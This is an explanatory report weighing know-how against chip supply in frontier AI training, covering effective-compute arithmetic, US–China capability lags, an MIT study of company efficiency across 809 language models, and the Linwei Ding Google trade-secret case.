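# Know-how versus chips: what decides whether a country can train frontier AI models

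## What training a frontier model takes, and how to weigh know-how against chips

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in the world at a given time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The US government has tried to keep it that way with export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also prosecutes people who steal AI companies' trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

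These policies rest on different guesses about what holds back followers, the companies and countries trying to reach the leaders' level. A stolen document changes little if the obstacle is a lack of chips, but it might substitute for thousands of processors if the obstacle is knowing how to use them. Both guesses are partly right, and judging how much each obstacle matters requires measuring chips and knowledge in a common unit.

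### How companies train a large model

A large language model uses a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Pre-training starts with random weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the words that actually followed, calculates how to change each weight slightly to improve the predictions, applies those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch. This stage takes weeks or months and covers trillions of words. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and a scoring program rewards the successful attempts.

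All of this consists of multiplication and addition, and a run's size is usually measured by the number of these operations (FLOP), called its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, but that figure is more speculative. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4.

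A current model also would not fit on one chip. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so ten of them would barely hold the weights, with almost no room for the intermediate results that training has to keep.

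Engineers split both the model and the training text across thousands of chips. Each chip often needs partial results from others before it can continue, and it does no useful arithmetic while it waits for a slower one. When one chip or cable fails, the whole run may stop and restart from the last saved copy of the weights, losing all the work done since then.

Besides chips, a training run needs data, which has become a product in its own right. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists multi-trillion-word collections scraped from the internet and elsewhere, examples people write for tasks the developer cares about, large sets of ratings comparing answers, and text produced by other AI models. A run also needs researchers to decide what to try, and their experiments take chips too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes most of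 AI companies' compute spending to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that could in principle copy what others have found, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

### Know-how on paper and in people

What researchers and engineers learn from those experiments is know-how, and some of it travels much more easily than the rest.

Algorithmic know-how is knowledge of model designs and training methods that get more capability from the same number of operations. Moonshot, for example, divided Kimi K3 into 896 specialised sub-networks and activates only 16 of them for any given request, so most of the weights require no arithmetic at any one moment. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences, perhaps just one, which a thief could take from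 an internal document or a chat channel. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.

Systems know-how is knowledge of how to make thousands of chips work together without stalling or failing. It includes how to divide the model, when to exchange results, how to find a chip that is slowing down the others, and how to restart in minutes rather than hours. Much of this knowledge is built into orchestration software, which assigns work to chips and recovers from faults, or held by the engineers who maintain it. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, argued in May 2025 that China had no equal to Nvidia's software and networking for running very large clusters (Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*).

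Hardware know-how covers the design and manufacture of chips, memory and the links between them. The documentation is extensive but not much help on its own. Toner points out that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey. A document can record the settings of a training run that worked, but it is less likely to record the twenty settings that failed, or how an engineer could tell that a sudden rise in error came from a faulty cable and not a bad batch of text. Toner notes that algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, when researchers change jobs. Hiring one of these researchers brings in the secret along with practical skill that a copied file would leave out.

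A trained model's weights are a product of know-how, not the know-how itself. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out. Whoever has the file can use the model immediately, without the team, months or money it took to train, and can modify it and build on it. To train a better model from scratch, they would still need everything else.

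### One formula for chips and know-how

All of these inputs fit into one product:

**effective compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can do under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves. Multiplying the first four factors gives the training compute, which is the number of operations the run performs. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability the model gains per operation, relative to a reference method that counts as 1. This factor also includes better training data, which increase how much the model learns per operation.

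Money and export controls mostly affect the number of chips and their peak speed. Hardware know-how raises peak speed and, for a country that has to make its own chips, the number available. It also raises utilisation a little, because faster memory and links reduce waiting. Systems know-how raises utilisation and determines how many chips a team can use in one run. Algorithmic know-how raises only the last factor. Any country can train for longer, but the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

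A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at full speed. At 40% utilisation it does 3.1 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. If better engineering raises utilisation to 55%, the same chips do 4.3 × 10²⁵ in the same time. The improvement has a compute multiplier of 55/40 = 1.375, meaning that it has the same effect as 1.375 times as many chips, so the owner would otherwise have had to buy 3,750 more.

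Systems know-how can raise utilisation to 100% at most, so a team at 40% could gain no more than a factor of 2.5, and a team at 55% no more than 1.8. Real runs stay well below that limit because chips that depend on each other must spend some time exchanging results. The gain is larger for a beginner. A team that goes from 10% to 55% utilisation multiplies its effective compute by 5.5, and a team whose runs keep crashing may not get a model at all without this knowledge.

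Better systems engineering can speed up a cluster running at 40% of its capacity by at most 2.5 times. Algorithmic efficiency has no known limit. There is presumably some minimum number of operations a model needs to learn a given skill, but nobody knows what it is, and improvements multiply, so three successive 2x gains make 8x. Moonshot claims that the design changes in Kimi K3 improved its scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. If that figure is right and is equivalent to having 2.5 times as much compute, one generation of model design gained as much as perfect systems engineering could on that cluster.

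The formula leaves out two things that matter for theft and copying. It counts only the final training run, so it misses the chips a follower saves by learning which experiments to skip. It also treats a multiplier as fixed, though some methods help more at larger scale. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with training compute. A follower with a small cluster gains less from such a method than the leader did.

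### What a multiplier is worth in months

The lag between countries is usually quoted in months, and converting a multiplier into months needs one more number, the speed at which the leader is moving. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. A follower with *m* times less effective compute stands where the leader stood *t* years ago, and since the leader has grown by *g* to the power *t* in the meantime, *g*ᵗ = *m*. Taking logarithms on both sides gives the time:

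**time saved (in years) = log(multiplier) / log(yearly growth of the leader's effective compute)**

The same expression gives the length of a lag if the ratio between leader and follower replaces the multiplier. Any logarithm base works.

By the usual round numbers, the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a threefold gain, so their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a secret with a 2x multiplier is worth about three months of progress, the 1.375x gain from better utilisation about six weeks, and a tenfold gap in compute about ten months. Unrelated gains multiply, so two 2x secrets are worth the same as one 4x secret, or about six months.

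Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute rise 24-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which is 3.9x a year rather than 5x. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with about an eighth of its training compute, so the trend depends on which model one ends with. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms may be too low, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports yearly gains higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 4x a year, the combined growth would be 16x, almost the same as the 15x implied by the original rates.

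A more recent estimate provides a check on the whole conversion. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in which a 16-fold advantage in training compute implies a lead of about 13 months if the follower cannot train on the leader's outputs. With 15x annual growth, the formula gives 12.3 months. Growth of about 13x a year would give exactly 13 months. The table shows how the results change if the leaders' compute growth slows to 2x a year (6x combined growth), or if algorithms improve 6x a year instead of 3x (30x combined growth).

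| Multiplier or gap | Leader grows 6x a year | Leader grows 15x a year | Leader grows 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.375x | 2.1 months | 1.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 2x | 4.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 2.5x | 6.1 months | 4.1 months | 3.2 months |
| 10x | 15.4 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 16x | 18.6 months | 12.3 months | 9.8 months |

The faster the leaders move, the less time a country gains from any given secret. The same is true of chips, and the leaders' pace does not change which of the two matters more.

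The conversion to months assumes ideal conditions, in which growth is steady, capability depends only on effective compute, and the follower puts its gain to work immediately. Epoch AI objects to the last assumption. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of a model's release would still have to find out which parts of the method really work, then launch a new training run, which might take three months.

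### Why the gain has to be one-sided

A follower's lag depends on the ratio between the leader's effective compute and its own, so doubling both leaves the lag unchanged. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips, a follower has 10,000 of the same type, and someone publishes a training method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. If both adopt it, both train better models than before, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute, which puts the follower about ten months behind. By Epoch AI's test, a company short of chips can catch up through better methods only if those methods help it much more than they help the leader.

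A stolen secret passes the test, at least at first, because the leader already has the benefit. In the example, a 2x method taken from the leader cuts the ratio from ten to five and the lag from about ten months to seven. The theft stops counting once the follower would have had the method anyway. Theft also cannot put a follower ahead of the leader. At best it makes their know-how equal, which leaves the whole difference in chips.

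A follower could also overtake the leader with an invention of its own, but this is harder because the leader may be able to learn from it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download, and they reveal the model's design, so American companies can study whatever produced the 2.5x gain. Epoch AI expects ideas to flow both ways in general, because big American companies follow the academic literature and researchers move from poorer laboratories to richer ones at least as readily as the reverse. It also doubts that companies with less compute innovate faster, since testing an idea at scale takes chips. It notes that scaling laws (the rules that relate a model's size and training compute to its performance) and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of chips.

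### The lag is shorter than the chips predict

So if know-how were equal, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips should be about ten months behind. The compute gap between the United States and China is at least that large. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. All such ratios are approximate because the number of chips China can make or buy is disputed.

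Most measures of the capability gap come out well under ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It takes each model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a public model from a closed developer first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days at its release in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

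Epoch AI's figures show a larger gap, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by anywhere from four to 14 months. Open-weight models from any country lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July 2026 that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

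Epoch AI measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that a model's score on a test follows

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, α a number for how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests puts all of them on a single scale, even models that never took the same test. A lag of six months then means that the leaders reached the follower's present value of C six months ago.

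In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148.2, a difference well inside the margin of error. Its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many as GPT-5's. By the report's conversion, an elevenfold gap in compute is equivalent to almost 11 months. Chips can also be wasted. Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI's models are inefficient for their size.

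A lag can also be converted back into a ratio of effective compute. 80,000 Hours reports a lag of six and a half months, which at 15x growth a year corresponds to a ratio of about 4.3. The ratio in chips is about 16, so Chinese developers must be making up a factor of nearly four by some means other than their own chips. With Raschka's figure of 93 days, the factor would be eight.

Part of the missing factor may come from how the gap is measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or not. If nine months is the truer figure, the missing factor shrinks to about two. Raschka cautions that, for all these figures, the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with models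 they had not released.

Heim argues that American companies have put only a fraction of their compute into training frontier models, so a Chinese company can come closer in a single run than the totals suggest. Similarly, a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it loses volume and variety. This explanation is limited, though, because the compute gap between the training runs for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 was still elevenfold.

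The remaining candidates all involve learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist rides close behind another to avoid the wind. Chinese developers can adopt proven American methods, read American developers' blog posts, buy the same training data more cheaply, and train on the outputs of American models (distillation). Spies can steal secrets or weights. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The Institute for Progress derives a 13-month lead from compute and estimates that distillation alone recovers about half of it. Epoch AI is more cautious. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, and doubts that copied innovations favour the follower enough to close the rest.

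Some of these channels have begun to close. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and stronger defences against distillation could widen the lag to nine months. If that happens, it will be evidence that the missing factor came largely from American chips and models, and less from Chinese companies' know-how.

Stolen documents are one channel among several, and data on 809 language models give some evidence of how much private technique there is to steal. For any theft, or any case of catching up without one, the value of the know-how depends on four things. The first is what the follower obtained, because a sentence about training, a cluster's software and a chip design each raise a different factor in the formula, and only some of those factors have a ceiling. The second is whether the follower used what it obtained, since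 an unopened file has a multiplier of 1. The third is whether it could have obtained the same knowledge legally, from a published paper, a new employee or a few more months of its own work. If so, the theft saved only that time. The fourth is what else it needed to apply the knowledge, such as chips, a factory or people who had done the job before.

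## What 809 language models show about compute and private technique

If unpublished methods give a company an advantage, its models should score higher than other companies' models trained with the same number of operations. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, all at MIT, looked for that advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their 2026 paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, uses "secret sauce" to mean whatever makes one developer consistently more efficient than another.

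### Turning a test score into a compute multiplier

Most of the models come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. The leaderboard listed each model's test scores, number of parameters and release date, but not how much text it was trained on. The researchers collected those figures from papers and developers' web pages. Companies like OpenAI don't publish the size of their models or the amount of training text, so the study uses estimates from LifeArchitect.AI for 16 closed models.

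The score is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to change the weights.

Scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, so the researchers convert each one into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 80% becomes 1.4. Log-odds rise in roughly a straight line with each tenfold increase in compute, which allows a simple equation:

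**log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect**

All models released in the same nine-to-twelve-month period share a period effect, which represents methods the whole field has learned. Each of ten major developers has its own company effect, which measures how far its models score above those of small developers with the same compute and release period. The model effect is whatever remains unexplained for a single model.

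By this equation, ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That lifts a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. Because compute and technique add to the same total, any effect converts into the extra compute that would have produced it:

**multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.789)**

Dividing an effect by 0.789 gives the base-10 logarithm of its compute multiplier. DeepSeek's company effect is 0.282, so its multiplier is 10^0.357, or 2.3x. Microsoft's is 1.407, or about 60x. The effect for the last period is 0.692, which means a developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than one in early 2023, a gain of about 3.5x a year.

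### Compute at the frontier, technique below it

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Company effects explain 14–18%, depending on whether the sample includes small developers, and 47% of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models. But Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the top models' scores to compute: 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

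Those percentages depend on where the count starts. The study's coefficients reproduce both if it starts at about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 20 million times fewer than GPT-4 took. Starting at 10²² would lower the share to about 52% for Llama 2 70B and about 81% for GPT-4.5. The difference between two models does not depend on the starting point, so it is a better guide. The table breaks down this difference for the best models and for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%.

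| Change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than the whole improvement. The −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 scored worse than its size, date and developer predict, while Llama 2 70B scored better than predicted. OpenAI's advantage over Meta contributed +0.3.

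Among small models, Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and company technique contributed as much as the field's shared knowledge. With small developers included, the compute needed to score 15% falls almost 8,000-fold. Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest company effects, both about 60x.

Part of this efficiency comes from other models. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then training it on the larger model's outputs, and the study's figure of 10²¹·⁴ operations covers only that training. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the company effect therefore combines training methods with better data and access to a strong teacher model. A follower that stole Microsoft's training code but not the data and the teacher would not get 60x.

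Companies don't reliably repeat their own best results either. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for differences between companies and periods. Some of that spread comes from specialised versions of the same model, since 770 of the models descend from 211 base models. But the spread also suggests that having a company's methods doesn't guarantee a good training run.

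### Weak points in the estimates

The frontier result depends heavily on one guess, that training GPT-4.5 took 10²⁷·⁶ operations, or 4 × 10²⁷. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out five months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the study's figure, frontier compute grew 500-fold, the contribution of compute falls to +2.1 and the model effect shrinks to about −0.5, but compute would still be by far the largest item.

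Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period. Compute again contributed the most, at +1.5, compared with +0.7 for shared progress and −0.3 for the company. This breakdown is rough because the printed total is +2.5, while the parts add up to +1.2 and the two scores differ by +1.8.

The compute formula also overestimates DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Like Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its sub-networks for each token. According to DeepSeek's published figures, it has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. The study's figure of 10²⁵·⁸ operations matches a calculation with all 671 billion, which gives about 18 times as much arithmetic as the run needed. DeepSeek's 2.3x is therefore probably too low, and the same error may affect closed models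 whose designs are not public.

Several company effects are also statistically weak. OpenAI's is 0.805, or 10.5x, but its standard error is 0.692, so the 95% range runs from about 0.2x to 550x. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not reliably different from zero either. Taken at face value, the estimates make OpenAI's technique 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. At 15x annual growth, a thief who obtained all of it would gain almost seven months, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

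Compute also seems to have a smaller effect in larger models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger half of the major developers' models, the compute coefficient fell from 0.789 to 0.467. Comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 using the coefficients from that fit gives +1.7 for compute, +0.8 for shared progress, +0.7 for the company and about −0.7 for the individual model. The two technique terms, shared progress and company, together nearly match compute. The fit uses 61 models, so it is weak evidence, but they are the part of the sample closest to the frontier.

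The choice of test also makes compute look more important. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute, then checked whether later models beat it. On MMLU-Pro that threshold held steady from 2024 into 2025, but on a hard mathematics test newer models kept exceeding it. In the MIT coefficients, the period effect also barely changed, from 0.702 in the middle period to 0.692 in the last. When Mertens and colleagues switched to mathematics, the shared gain rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models rose from 41x to 186x.

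The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Including them makes frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The omission matters for judging the value of private techniques, because reasoning was one of the largest advances of the period, improving results on some tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

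### How fast algorithms improve

The usual estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a curve to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same result as a halving every 8.4 months. Later estimates tend to be higher when they come from published models and lower when they come from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with old and new designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Patel and Han (2026) trained each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 on each year's public text collection in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The ranges in the table are not all the same kind of interval.

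| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 published models | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues | frontier models on a combined scale | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | best guess, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x |
| Patel and Han | experiments up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

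*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a problem with estimates from published models. Companies choose how much compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are. If they give their best methods the largest runs, a regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. If companies with good methods use less compute, the regression underestimates the effect of compute. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The company effects in the MIT equation remove lasting differences between developers, but compute still looks more important than it is when a company reserves its largest run for its best methods.

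Training data also explain some of the disagreement. At 10¹⁹ operations, Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better text between 2019 and 2025, but only a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues hold the text constant, so they exclude the gain from better text.

### Methods that work better with more compute

The other explanation for the low experimental figures is that small experiments cannot reveal methods whose benefit grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network records word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The combined improvement was 7.9x over an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, while multiplying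 the separate gains predicts 21.7x.

Then they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at a loose error target and 29x at a stricter one that takes more compute to reach. By extrapolation it was about 77x at the scale of training runs in 2017. In each case the avoidable part of the error falls as a power of compute:

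**error above the minimum = A × compute^(−α)**

The fitted exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 = 1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

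The curves give a total gain of 3,360x since the LSTM when extended to the 1.3 × 10²² operations typical of notable models in 2023. The move to early Transformers accounts for 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, accounts for another 3.7x, and the remaining changes together give 2.6x. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

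The extrapolation spans more than four orders of magnitude, and varying the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes keep the largest share throughout. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, reaching 7x or 20x where Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x.

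### What a follower with fewer chips gains

For a method that behaves like the Transformer, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would get about a third of the leader's multiplier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, a follower that had reached its compute limit would gain nothing from stealing another algorithm until it had more chips.

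Scale dependence also lengthens the expected lag. A follower with equal know-how and a tenth of the leader's compute would be ten months behind if the threefold yearly gain from algorithms were available at any scale. If the whole gain instead comes from applying known methods to ever larger runs, the follower gets it only as its own compute grows. The lag then depends only on the leader's fivefold yearly growth in compute, and is log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. The true figure is presumably between the two. Most measured lags of Chinese developers are under ten months, so scale dependence makes them harder to explain by shared methods and leaves more to be explained by distillation and other ways of learning from finished models.

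A secret of this kind could still save a follower many experiments. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test and show a large benefit only in a large one. A company that cannot afford large tests may never find it, but could learn from a sentence in a leader's internal chat what to try in its one big run. The advantage may not last, because a method becomes easier to notice as its benefit grows with scale. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, so a follower whose compute is growing would probably find such a method anyway.

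Know-how about data may instead matter more for small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps these models most because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones can absorb nearly everything. If so, a leader's recipe for selecting text would be worth more to a follower with few chips than to the leader, at least for small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers with a long-term compute limit would look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

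### The know-how that an operation count misses

All of these multipliers concern algorithms and data. The MIT formula of 6 × parameters × tokens counts the arithmetic needed to train a model, regardless of how long the chips take. Two companies that train the same model on the same text therefore have the same compute in the study, even if one leaves its chips idle so often that it needs several times as many to finish in the same time.

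Systems know-how affects the data indirectly. Better orchestration software lets a company complete a larger run on the chips it has, and the larger run appears in the equation as more compute. Some of the +2.9 that the study attributes to scale must therefore come from engineering, because nobody could have increased frontier compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands without software that keeps far larger clusters running. Gundlach and colleagues likewise exclude techniques for splitting a model across chips, which make large runs feasible without reducing the number of operations. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research since 2019 was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

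The value of a stolen orchestration system depends on how badly the follower's own cluster runs, so it can't be estimated from DeepSeek's 2.3x or Microsoft's 60x.

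## The Google documents taken by Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was preparing to run start-ups in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, this was the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. The judge threw out the espionage part of the verdict that August.

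The stolen secrets described Google's chips and how the company links thousands of them and keeps them in use. This is largely the systems know-how that a count of computing operations leaves out. Prosecutors never showed that anyone built anything from the secrets, so the case provides no measure of how much they help. It did produce a detailed public list of what Ding took and more than two years of argument over its value.

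### From the first upload to the FBI search

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped GPUs, the processors most companies use for AI, run efficiently in its data centres. In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next year and a half, according to The Wire China. The delivery company Meituan turned him down because he lacked experience in GPU research and development. Another company's technical department worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it so tightly.

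Rongshu Lianzhi, a Beijing start-up that worked on training AI while keeping data private, was more interested. Its chairman, Yuan Ye, spoke to Ding by video in May 2022. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files to his personal Google account, and in June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800.

Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed authors' names and folder labels, which the company's monitoring software relied on. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the uploads from May 2022 to 2 May 2023 and the charged thefts from 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023.

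In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. He wrote that the documents were confidential but "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". He was only partly right in law, because engineers can take their general skills to a new job but not trade secrets they have memorised.

Ding was in China from the end of October 2022 until March 2023. By February, three months after ChatGPT appeared, he and Yuan had a "Plan C" to buy a large number of chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer able to train a large language model. They sought $5–8 million and in April met IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, none of which invested. Sinovation accepted that there was a market but wanted a deeper explanation of the implementation before judging whether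 the plan was feasible. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

Ding left Rongshu in late April and continued with his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell orchestration software called Cluster Management System. He won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. Prosecutors said that his application included a video that presented Google's technology as his own, and a reference from an email account he had set up in a Google vice-president's name. MiraclePlus pays $300,000 for 7% of every company it admits, so its investment is weak evidence of the product's quality.

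Ding's company, Zhisuan, had two full-time employees and one part-time employee when he presented at the programme's investor day in November 2023. He promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of tens of thousands of chips and adapt it to Chinese conditions. One slide listed him among fewer than ten people in the world able to build such a platform.

Google's security team noticed in early December that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. It accepted his signed statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the matter. That month he also downloaded the earlier files from the cloud to his own computer. Then an outsider told Google about the Beijing presentation, and Google searched Ding's records and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

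### How much he took

Published totals for the theft vary widely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,255 files, about 14,000 pages | Everything that Ding copied between spring 2022 and spring 2023, by the prosecutors' count at trial |
| More than 500 files | The same uploads in the first indictment, of March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same uploads in the superseding indictment, of February 2025 |
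| 105 documents | Those that prosecutors charged as trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages (2,425 in one account) | Pages that prosecutors said contained secrets |
| 112 alleged secrets | The number that the defence used after the trial |

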